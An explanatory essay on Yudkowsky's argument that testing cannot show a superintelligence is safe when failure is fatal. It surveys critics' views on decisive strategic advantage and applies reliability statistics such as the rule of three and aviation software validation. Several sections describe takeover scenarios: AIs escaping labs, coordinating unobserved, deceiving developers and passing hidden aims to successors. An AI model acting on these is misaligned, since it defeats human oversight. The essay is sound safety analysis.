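# Why testing cannot show that a superintelligent system is safe when its failures would be fatal

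## What is the argument?

Engineers mostly find out whether a machine is safe by building it, watching where it fails and fixing the faults. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, argues that this method fails for an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, because a fatal failure would leave nobody to learn from it and every safe test takes place under conditions different from those in which the AI could cause one. His argument is about what people can know before they rely on such a machine, so it would hold even if the machine turned out to be harmless.

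Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and dates his work on the problem to 2001. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the book's central claim is that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. The argument about testing is one of the arguments for that claim but does not depend on it, and some people who think Yudkowsky is far too pessimistic accept much of it.

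### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses humans in all the abilities that matter, including science, strategy and persuasion. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines it in nearly the same way and also lists economic and military ability. MIRI expects superintelligence to follow quickly after AI that can do anything a human can do, which the leading AI companies say they are trying to build. Yudkowsky (2006) complained in a draft book chapter that the word "intelligence" brings to mind a gifted professor, when the better comparison is between humans and other animals. Humans had no great advantage in claws, teeth or armour, but their intelligence allowed them to build tanks.

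Alignment means giving an AI aims that keep it from harming or disempowering people even when it could. That last condition matters, since an AI may do no harm simply because it is weak. Yudkowsky remarks in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous could try a sponge. His standard for success is otherwise low. He would accept an AI that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, even if it did not share human values exactly.

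Alignment is hard to check partly because of how developers make modern AI. They train it rather than writing its aims in code. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well by some measure. This shapes the system's behaviour, but Yudkowsky says nobody has a general way to give the system a chosen aim or to verify that it has that aim. Good behaviour could come from a system with good aims or from one that behaves well to mislead its makers.

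Validation means showing by trial that a system does what is needed under the conditions in which people will use it. Assurance is a broader term for justified confidence that a system is safe, based on any mix of tests, theory and argument. Driving loaded lorries across a new bridge is validation, but the engineer who promised beforehand that it would carry 30-ton vehicles already had some assurance from calculation and a safety margin. Yudkowsky uses this example and adds that the engineer only has to design one bridge for which the promise is true, not predict whether any arbitrary structure will hold. He also mentions chip makers, who cannot send out a patch for a faulty chip with 155 million transistors, so they guide a computer through a formal proof that the design is right. People who understand what they are building can therefore have assurance before they test it.

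### What trial and error needs

Suppose a new model of toaster catches fire. The maker hears about it, takes one apart, finds a thermostat that sticks, and sells a better toaster the following year. This required somebody to see the failure, and the people who needed to learn from it to survive and work out the cause. They also had to be able to try again in kitchens much like the earlier ones, so that a repair that worked on the bench would work in use and a failed repair would show up as another fire.

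Most of the world's safety rests on some version of trial and error. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the reactive approach, which is to "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience." He points out that it has served humanity even through terrible events such as the Chernobyl reactor accident, the Bhopal gas leak, influenza epidemics and two world wars. These events killed a great many people, but many others survived and changed their reactors, chemical plants and hospitals.

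Each of these conditions is in doubt for a superintelligence. An AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive the people inspecting it, so they may not see the failure coming. Developers cannot tell why a system did something by looking at the numbers inside it. A repair that works on today's system may not work on a much more capable one. A failure that kills everyone is worse than any of these problems, because nobody is left to learn from it, however visible it was and however simple its cause.

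### The premises

Conditions are "safe-to-test" when the AI could not kill or disempower humanity even if it tried, and "lethal" when one AI or a group of AIs could. A "critical try" is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. The argument has four premises.

1. Some attempt to build and run a powerful AI will be a critical try.
2. Nobody can test an AI under lethal conditions without staking everyone's life on the result.
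3. What people learn under safe-to-test conditions may not carry over to lethal conditions.
4. Present understanding of AI is too weak to bridge that gap.

If all four are true, nobody can validate a superintelligence before depending on it, and nobody currently has another source of assurance that it is safe. Some parts of this argument are nearly true by definition, and others are empirical claims that could turn out to be false.

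Premise 2 comes closest to being a definition. If an AI could kill everyone by trying, then running it to see whether it tries already puts everyone at risk. A more secure laboratory does not help, because if it could contain the AI, the test would no longer cover the case in which the AI is able to kill everyone. A well-aligned AI would pass the test, so the premise does not imply that the test would end in disaster, but people would get the evidence only after taking the risk it was supposed to rule out.

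Premise 1 is part logic and part prediction. It is logically true that if lethal conditions ever arise, there must be a first time. The claim that they will arise is a prediction. It depends on somebody building an AI of the necessary power, and on that AI being capable of winning against whatever people, institutions and other AIs stand in its way. Writers also differ on whether there would be one such moment or several kinds.

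It is easy to slide from the truism in premise 3, that test conditions differ from lethal ones, to a stronger claim. Engineers call it a distribution shift when people use a system in situations that differ from those in which it was trained or tested. Here the shift is unavoidable, because under lethal conditions the AI has an option that it did not have under test. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, the online supplement that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for their book, illustrates this with a co-worker named Bob, whom someone is thinking of making dictator of a country. Making Bob mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up and refuse him the job, and he has no army with which to intimidate the parliament.

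The stronger claim, which is not true by definition, is that this difference is likely to affect how the AI behaves. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* on LessWrong, one participant objected that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because conditions can differ without differing in any relevant respect. The objection is fair as far as it goes, so Yudkowsky needs specific reasons to think this shift is a bad one. One of his reasons is that the AI has an incentive to betray people only when betrayal could succeed. Another is that the AI itself will have changed by then, since it will be far more capable and earlier AIs may have designed it. Finally, some problems may appear only at a high level of ability. How strong these reasons are is an empirical matter.

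Premise 4 is a wholly empirical claim about what people understand at a given time, so it could stop being true. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that nobody knew what was going on inside AI systems. In 2026 he compared their makers to alchemists, who also had observations and recipes that worked but could not say which new recipe would work or why. He accepts that this could change. In a thought experiment, he says that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

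A review of the 2025 book, published in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, lists three questions that the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. All three are empirical. The difficulty of alignment bears on how much understanding would be enough. Whether an overthrow would succeed bears on premise 1. What happens beforehand determines how much people will have learned and how different the lethal case will be from anything they have seen.

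The four premises support the conclusion that nobody can show that a superintelligent system is safe, but not the claim in the book's title that it will kill everyone. For that, Yudkowsky needs further claims, which *AGI Ruin* sets out at its start: intelligence can serve almost any goal, most goals give an AI reason to gather resources and remove whoever might interfere, and present methods cannot aim an AI at the right goals. Someone could reject the last of these and believe that superintelligence will probably turn out well, but would still have to admit that no test has shown it. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky had already written that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not in itself deadly to people who know that they do not know. The obvious path to catastrophe, he wrote, is the mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly.

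### How the wording developed

The oldest part of the argument is about error in general. Bostrom's 2002 paper defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He writes that with such risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors," so people must act on foresight and be willing to pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong. His list of possible disasters includes "badly programmed superintelligence," with the example of an AI that turns the solar system into a calculating device because someone set it a mathematical problem. But his remark about errors applies just as much to nuclear war and engineered viruses, and he does not yet say that a test of a weaker AI might mislead the people who run it.

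Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) tells a story about the US Army, which he warns may be apocryphal. Researchers wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. They had 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, and trained the network on half of each. It classified all the remaining photographs correctly, but when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather. Their test used new photographs, but it missed the error because the weather differed in the same way as in the training photographs.

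Yudkowsky then applies the lesson to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested teaching simple machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and posture, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. While such an AI is weak, it can produce smiling faces only by doing things people like. Once it is superhuman and can manufacture things itself, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Its makers would have seen it work well throughout development, and by the time they saw otherwise, it could resist correction. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank network does not hold for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in general, and he had by then replaced the proposal with a different one. But the general worry, an early form of premise 3, does not depend on smiles. It is that the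 context changes between the stage when people can correct the AI and the stage when they cannot.

The phrase that stuck, "first critical try", comes from the third point of *AGI Ruin*, which says that people have to get alignment right the first time they operate at a dangerous level of intelligence. Yudkowsky's examples of that level are an AI that can design molecular machinery and find a person to mix the ingredients, and an AI that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He says that if every catastrophe sent humanity back four years to try again, people would work out within a century which ideas were sound. A later point says that developers cannot train an AI by letting it do lethal things and marking them as wrong, so whatever good conduct they instil under safe conditions has to hold across a large shift to dangerous ones. He treats shortage of time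 as a separate problem, since he expects other builders to reach the same capability within a few years of the first. Even with unlimited time, he thinks, having only one try would threaten humanity by historical standards.

The chapter "A Cursed Problem" in the 2025 book calls the two sides of this division Before and After. Before, the AI is too weak to kill everyone and cannot resist attempts to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. The supplement adds an argument that even ingenious laboratory work does not close this gap. Suppose researchers could read an AI's mind well enough to stage a fake opportunity for takeover and watch what it did. They would still need to know that its state in the laboratory matched the state it would be in when the opportunity was real, and they would be relying on an "untested theory of cognition" to tell them.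 The theory would get its first full test when the AI could really win. This ties premise 4 to premise 3 more tightly than the earlier texts did, because evidence from weaker systems is only as reliable as the theory used to apply it to an AI that could win.

In 2026 Yudkowsky restated this argument at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Most of the essay draws on examples from other fields, particularly space probes and France's Maginot Line. It also argues that seeing how a person handles ten dollars can't show whether they are fit to handle a billion, even if they stay the same, because they can work out when stealing would pay. Yudkowsky writes that a theory of how to survive superintelligence has to come "only from experiments that don't kill everyone on Earth if they fail." He chose the new name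 because listeners in the AI field had taken "one shot" to mean something he had not said, and he hoped "irretrievability" would be harder to misunderstand.

### What Yudkowsky says he is not claiming

He accepts that people can learn from weaker AI. *AGI Ruin* says, in the same point that introduces the critical try, that people "can gather all sorts of information beforehand" from systems that will not kill them. The 2026 essay makes a similar concession about spacecraft, saying that earlier missions helped later ones and that a probe launched with less experience would have failed sooner. But he denies that such learning makes the first lethal case a repetition of earlier ones.

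The argument requires only that people pass, at whatever speed, from conditions in which they can recover from failure to conditions in which they cannot, and that when the decisive failure comes, they have too little time to learn from it and rebuild. This does not require a sudden takeover. An army that crosses a border one battalion at a time can still win before the defenders have redesigned their forts. Critics often connect the argument with "FOOM", slang for an AI that improves itself to overwhelming power in a very short time. Yudkowsky does think that fast gains in ability are likely, but the argument does not depend on them. Slow progress would give people more to study, which makes it relevant to premises 3 and 4, but it would not by itself prevent the change in conditions.

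He is angriest at being misread as wanting alignment worked out from pure theory, without experiment. "I have never said anything like this," he writes in a footnote, and he blames the impression on papers containing mathematics that MIRI published around 2015. He says that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle, and that MIRI knew this from the start. The impression has a little more basis than he allows, because the 2006 draft praises machine-checked proof and suggests that an AI might use something like it to keep its goals stable while rewriting its own code. However, that is a technique for preserving goals, and it leaves open how anyone would give the AI the right ones or know that they had.

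Yudkowsky accepts that people will make some mistakes with superintelligence that kill nobody; his argument is about mistakes severe enough to be fatal. He also does not think that having several superintelligences police one another would solve the problem. If the policing scheme failed, everyone would be dead, so people would have to get the scheme right without a full test. Separately, he believes that the superintelligences would strike a bargain among themselves and leave humans out.

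The essay is less clear about how far its opponents disagree with it. It accuses AI companies and some AI professionals of distortion, but only in general terms. A commenter on *Irretrievability* quoted particular people, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and judged that they do misrepresent its core point, though some also make valid points. Another reader found the quoted remarks reasonable and replied that these people seem to accept that there is a first critical try, but think that earlier experiments and help from earlier AIs might teach people enough to pass it. On this reading, the two sides disagree about how much of what people learn while failure is still survivable carries over to the critical try, and the reader found nothing in the essay that settles how much. That seems right, because the comparisons with trustees and dictators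 show why the amount might be small, but not how small it is for AI.

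## Must there be a moment when failure cannot be undone?

The first premise says that some attempt to build and run a powerful AI will be a critical try. Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2024 that anyone who acts on an assumption makes a critical try with respect to that assumption if they could not recover from being wrong. In this sense the premise is bound to be true, but drinking water can be a critical try too. Someone who sips from a new bottle assumes that the water isn't poisoned, and if it were, they would die without a chance to learn from the mistake. They are right to drink anyway because bottled water hardly ever contains poison, and a critical try is worrying only when failure is fairly likely.

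Carlsmith also distinguishes being unsure from being in danger. Suppose some scientists want to run a small experiment near a supervolcano, and they think there is a 10% chance that it will cause an eruption that ends humanity. They should not run it. But perhaps no experiment of that size could set off the volcano, so they would survive even if they ran it carelessly. He thinks some decisions about AI could be like this. Developers might not know whether a system is only pretending to be aligned, even though their training method never produces systems that pretend. They would be taking a terrible risk as far as they could tell, but they would not need any special skill to survive it.

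The AI researcher Matthew Barnett raised a related doubt in the discussion of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He asked what "one-shot" adds to "extinction", since nobody recovers from any kind of extinction, and offered an approaching asteroid as a test case. One reader answered that an asteroid mostly sets a deadline. With enough warning, people could send up a mission, watch it fail and send another. But if they relied on a shield close to the Earth, they would find out whether it worked only when the asteroid arrived, too late to build a better one. Launching a superintelligence resembles relying on the shield, because a superintelligence that went wrong could stop people from launching another. Premise 1 is therefore more specific than the claim that extinction is permanent.

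### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith looks for the critical try at the point where AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could take over the world if it chose to. From then on, people's safety depends on its motives. He describes four kinds of advantage and asks how far people could avoid each while still building superhuman AI.

An AI with a unilateral advantage could take over without help from any other AI, so disaster would require only that it tried. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this situation, and that they should try to. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any one AI, by spreading power widely and continually improving their defences. That would be difficult if an AI could copy or improve itself very quickly, or started far ahead of everyone else.

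The answer depends largely on what counts as one AI. Carlsmith roughly treats many copies of a model as a single agent if they share an origin and want the same outcome for the world, and as separate agents if each cares only about its own survival. A company running a million copies of one model might have a million agents or just one, and people could not tell which by counting machines.

A group of AIs has a coordinated advantage if they could take over together and are able to coordinate to do so. Disaster would follow only if enough of them chose to take part. Carlsmith expects a coordinated advantage to be harder to avoid than a unilateral one, partly because people may need AIs to protect them from other AIs. They might use one superintelligent system to defend their computers against another, or to supervise an assistant whose work they cannot follow. An army run by AI might be the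 only defence against another such army. As people rely on AIs for more of their protection, those AIs together come closer to being able to overpower them.

The AIs might still be unable to organise a revolt, because they might have no way to communicate without people noticing. People could also rely less on AI agents for protection by using tools whose behaviour they can check, AI that does not pursue its own goals, or technologies that favour the defender. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat better than humans, but he doubts it would hold against far more capable ones working in ways people don't understand. He thinks some group of AIs will probably have this kind of advantage eventually if development continues unchecked.

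AIs could also overwhelm people without coordinating. For example, one might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across server farms, and a few days later another might do the same in a different country without having heard of the first. If enough AIs did this, people could lose control even while the AIs were fighting one another. Carlsmith uses the term "short-term correlated advantage" for a situation in which humanity could not recover if many AIs sought power within a short period. He thinks this is harder to avoid than a coordinated advantage, because cutting off communication between the AIs would not remove the danger.

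For disaster to happen this way, many AIs would have to make the same choice at nearly the same time, which would be less of a coincidence if they were all responding to one event. A war or natural disaster could weaken human defences and give every misaligned AI a better chance at once. The first escape could also prompt other AIs to act, because they might expect tighter controls if people recaptured the escaped AI, or might want a share of what it gained if it won.

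The fourth kind, a long-term correlated advantage, exists when humanity could not recover even from power-seeking spread over a longer period. This is more dangerous because the AIs' choices would not have to fall so close together. It is also easier to prevent, because if six months pass between two escapes, people have a chance to deal with the first AI and regain full control before the second one acts.

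Something like these advantages already exists in human society. No one today could take over the world alone, but some groups might be able to take over, at least within a single country. Carlsmith asks how much people's comfort with this depends on trusting those groups' motives, how much depends on other things, and whether those other things would also restrain AIs. The question seems useful for anyone who finds the idea of a critical try exotic.

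Failure may also become impossible to undo before any AI has a decisive strategic advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in the discussion of *Irretrievability* that developers will probably use each generation of AI to build the next. An AI too weak to take over could then pass its own aims to its successor while persuading the company that everything was going well, and the mistake would be fatal if people never discovered it.

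### Gradual progress and rival AIs

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, makes the gradualist objection in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He does not expect a single moment when AI becomes superhuman, because its skills will pass human level at different times. Meanwhile, he expects people to use AI to strengthen their defences and to study how to control it. On this view they have more than one chance, because failures would become steadily larger and more visible long before one could kill everyone. He thinks it very unlikely that a misaligned model would behave perfectly while it waited for a later generation to take over. It would have to care only about takeover and regard the later model's victory as its own.

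Yudkowsky gave Barak his usual reply, that gradual progress does not remove the gap. Another participant gave an example of how smooth growth in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the chance that an AI would succeed at taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try once the chance reaches 23%. Its makers see nothing wrong for 22 days, and on the next day it tries to take over.

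This example only partly supports Yudkowsky, because an attempt with a 23% chance of success usually fails, and people could then learn from it. An AI might even act on a 10% chance if it expected a stronger rival to replace it soon. But an AI that waited for a 99% chance would give almost no warning. Barak adds that if many copies of AIs from several companies each decided when to escape, people would probably detect some of them. That is a good reason to expect warnings, unless the AIs all wait until they are nearly certain to win.

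Kokotajlo and Barak both expect fairly continuous progress, but they disagree about how many informative failures will occur in the time available. Kokotajlo expects very few such warnings. He told Barak that he expects progress to be so fast that no AI will take over its developer's computers, cause trouble and be stopped before another AI manages a lasting takeover. Barak expects many companies to release new models often, with only modest differences between one and the next.

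In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky also calls it a fallacy of composition to assume that a project can be retried because its parts can be. An athletic shoe company can try out many designs, but if the business fails, its founders usually won't have the money or hope to start another. Similarly, developers may correct thousands of faults in their AIs and still have only one try at the transition to superintelligence. The argument shows that there can be a critical try even when small failures are recoverable, but not how far correcting those failures reduces the chance of a fatal one, which is what Barak cares about.

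Barak grants that if AI models become deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure and all suddenly act with malice, they could do unlimited damage, quite possibly up to extinction. He considers this unlikely because he expects repeated failures beforehand. If things still ended badly, he says, people would have had many chances to prevent it and missed them all. So he accepts that people could come to depend on AIs collectively behaving well, which in Carlsmith's terms is a coordinated or correlated advantage.

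Yudkowsky and Soares also allowed for more than one AI. In the supplement to their book, they define the lethal stage as the time after "a superintelligence or set of superintelligences" could kill people if it preferred to. Critics who assume a single AI opposing humanity are therefore answering a narrower claim than the one in the supplement.

The hope that AIs would police one another challenges premise 1 more directly. If other AIs could always defeat one that rebelled, people would survive the rebellion and could try again. Yudkowsky replies that people get only one try at the policing scheme. That is right about a failure of the whole scheme, but parts of it could fail without killing everyone, and people could study those failures. Disaster would also require a whole group of AIs to choose to take over, not just one, and the group would have to include those meant to prevent it. That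 would make people much safer if the AIs had independent faults, but it would help less if similar training had given them all the same fault.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to strike a bargain that none of them could improve on without making another worse off. If people had not learned to align any of them, the superintelligences would give something up by leaving the Earth and its sunlight to humans, and would gain nothing they wanted. They would not keep to the original legal order just because people had placed them in it. This argument assumes that the AIs could trust one another to keep the bargain and that none of them cared enough about people to insist that people get a share. Carlsmith's suggestion of keeping AIs from communicating unobserved is meant for an earlier stage, when they may not yet be capable of such a bargain.

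### First try or last try?

Some critics would replace "first try" with "last try", because an AI able to overpower humanity would come after many general AI systems that could not. Barnett made fun of the usual wording by saying he might as well claim that humanity's first try at surviving AI was GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019.

Both descriptions can be correct, because the same AI could be the last in a long series of models and the first able to take over. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Kokotajlo suggested treating "first" as a matter of degree, depending on how much an attempt differs from everything before it. Launching a space capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts to the International Space Station and back is hardly a first try, even with different astronauts. The first launch into orbit differed far more from earlier flights. If we call an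 AI the first of its kind, we are therefore saying that its differences from earlier AIs matter, which is premise 3. The critics' wording emphasizes how much experience people will have by then, but does not show that it will be enough.

### A risk at every level

People can describe the danger without settling whether there is one decisive moment. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, does this in a comment on *Irretrievability*. He says that at each level of AI capability there is some probability of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, and that people can lower it by preparing while they have only less capable AIs. In his account, humanity passes through a limited number of levels until either a catastrophe happens or people hand control to AIs that will manage the remaining dangers properly.

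Marks states this in words, but it is easy to turn into a formula. Let p₁ be the probability of catastrophe at level 1, p₂ the probability at level 2 if people have survived level 1, and so on. The chance of surviving a level is 1 minus its risk, and people have to survive every level. The total probability of catastrophe over n levels is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The formula does not require the risks to be independent, because each is conditional on what happened at the earlier levels. The table applies the formula to five levels. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates by Marks or anyone else.

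| How the risk changes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | about 23% |
| Halves each time | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.63% | 0.31% | about 9% |
| Doubles each time | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | about 92% |

If the risk stays at 5% per level, for example, the chance of getting through all five levels is 0.95^5, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of catastrophe. All three cases start with a 5% risk, so the large difference between their totals comes from what happens to the risk at later levels.

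The total chance of failure also depends on the number of levels. If the risk stays at 5% per level, the total passes one half at the fourteenth level and keeps rising towards certainty, but if the risk halves each time, the total never reaches 10%. Kokotajlo made a similar point with larger numbers. Two critical tries, each with an independent one-third chance of failure, give a total chance of failure of about 56%.

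Unless the risk keeps shrinking, people need the series to end at some point. Yudkowsky believes that an AI above a certain level could easily align its successor, but he suspects that a data centre full of AIs as clever as human geniuses might fall short of that level. He would still count such AIs as a victory if they could make the world stable and recognise that they did not know how to align the next system. Another reader objected that competing AIs might keep building successors for a very long time, and that every generation would have to preserve its concern for people without a mistake.

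We can express Yudkowsky's view as a series of small risks followed by a very large one when AI becomes able to win. If the risk were 1% at each of four levels and 90% at the fifth, the total would be about 90%, nearly all of it from the last level, so calling the danger gradual would not help much. If good preparation had cut the risk at the fifth level to 1%, the total would be about 5%, and it would not help much to insist that this level was a critical try.

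For a deliberate takeover, the risk at each level of ability is the chance that some AI or group of AIs makes a serious attempt, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Carlsmith's proposals for spreading power and preventing coordination mainly reduce the chance of success, while alignment reduces the chance of an attempt. A misaligned AI that judges its position well is more likely to make an attempt when it is more likely to win, so greater ability could raise both chances unless people's defences and alignment methods also improve.

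Marks thinks preparation can lower the total substantially. This preparation includes researching how to align and control weaker systems, strengthening the world's defences, and getting weaker AIs to do useful work such as further alignment research. How well this works would depend on how long people have with the weaker systems, how seriously they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble the later ones. Marks still takes the danger seriously, and wrote in 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within the next few years.

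Kokotajlo accepts that people could reduce the risk in these ways, but he doubts that companies racing one another will do enough. If there were only one critical try and developers were only as over-optimistic as people usually are, he guesses they would have about a two-thirds chance of success. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies carry on with their present plans, after allowing for several such tries, poor understanding of how AI works, secrecy between companies and, above all, the pressure to keep ahead of competitors. His overall estimate of doom is lower because governments might agree on rules that slow the race. He says he has no neat way to calculate these figures, and they are best read as his judgement.

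Marks said that *Irretrievability* did not change his mind, because he already accepted that there would be critical tries. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how far work with weaker AIs can lower the risk at the capability levels where AI could win.

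## What does a record without catastrophe show?

Calculating the total risk over several levels of AI capability requires a probability of catastrophe at each level. Engineers usually estimate such probabilities by counting failures, but for a catastrophe that kills everyone, the count stays at zero as long as anyone is alive to make it. A count of zero is hard to interpret because a short run of successes is compatible with quite a high risk, and because nobody would survive to record any other result.

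### How many successes would be enough?

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing each time people run it, and that no run affects another. It gets through one run with probability 1 − p, and through n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians then ask how large p could be before a clean record became surprising. By convention, a record is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The largest p that a clean record leaves open therefore satisfies:

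(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np is about 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. The table compares this approximation with the exact bound.

| Trials without failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
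|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | too few trials |
| 3 | 63% | too few trials |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% |

The bound is not an estimate of the risk. A system that has completed 100 trials without a failure may be perfectly safe, but the trials alone do not rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%.

Suppose people would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance that running a superintelligence kills everyone. This figure is only illustrative, and it isn't very cautious, since with eight billion people alive it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. To show by trial that the risk is no higher, they would need about 30,000 independent trials without a catastrophe, under conditions where failure would be fatal. Running 30,000 copies of one AI at once would not provide independent trials, because the copies would share any flaw in their aims.

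Such a programme would carry a far greater risk than the one it was meant to rule out. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000 per trial, 30,000 trials would have a 95% chance of causing extinction. If the AI were ten times safer, the chance would still be 26%. For the whole programme to carry a risk of only 1 in 10,000, the risk per trial would have to be about 1 in 300 million, and the trials would be unnecessary if we already knew it was that low.

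### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of sample size long before anyone applied it to AI. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures in airliner systems to happen less than once in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this requirement reasonable. A system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they argued that nobody could show that complex software met the requirement.

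In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing a single unit would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once. Testing 10,000 units would reduce the wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Even if engineers could wait long enough to see one failure, stopping the test there would give a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

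Programmers can also test software, fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but reaching very high reliability this way would take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program had failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Those that remain are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing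 requires running the repaired program for a long time again.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But people make similar mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini note that some inputs are difficult, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

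Butler and Finelli show how easily testers could miss a weakness shared by different versions of a system. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that, because of a shared weakness, two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting a century would probably reveal no joint failure. The testers might then assume that the versions fail independently and conclude that the system was over 300 times safer than it was. The hope that rival AIs would keep one another in check depends on a similar assumption that their faults are independent.

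### What people bring to the test

All of these calculations concern the record alone. People usually know something else about a system before they test it, and Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to take this into account. In the Bayesian approach, a person starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, and then sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

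t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, then, this person would give the system even odds of lasting another 1,000. To give it even odds of lasting a further billion hours, they would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

They give a similar formula for a method of building things. If all n products made so far have met the requirement, a person with no earlier opinion should put the chance that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If we apply this formula to critical tries, three successes would leave a 20% expected chance of failure on the fourth. Reducing that to 1 in 10,000 would take nearly 10,000 successes, which is as impractical as the 30,000 required by the rule of three. The rule of three requires more because it gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence, while this formula gives an average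 expectation.

Strong prior beliefs would change the result, and people do cross new bridges without waiting for thousands of earlier crossings. But the confidence then comes almost entirely from whatever justified those beliefs, rather than from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours but will test it for only a thousand. The tester essentially has to hold that belief before the test starts. Littlewood and Strigini add that such beliefs need a scientific foundation, and they did not think a programming method's reputation supplied one.

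Very reliable systems may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People learned how reliable the switches were from the statistics of many copies in ordinary use, and something similar happens with aircraft. Aviation authorities accepted that they could not measure the probability of software errors well enough, so they certified software for following good practice and set no numerical targets for such errors. Littlewood and Strigini did not consider good practice a sufficient substitute for measurement.

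Faster computers have since let engineers simulate very extensive testing. Looking back after two decades, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that once the number of trials is large enough, confidence comes to depend on whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks the answers marks them correctly. AI developers can likewise put a model through millions of simulated situations, but those count towards the 30,000 only if they resemble the real case in the ways that matter.

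The same article recommends paying more attention to the "probability of perfection", the chance that a system contains no relevant fault. A fair objection to the rule of three is that an AI with no disposition to harm people might have no failure rate to measure, so running it 30,000 times would be no riskier than running it once. But people would need evidence that the AI was free of the fault, and a few clean runs provide very little, since a faulty system would often produce them too.

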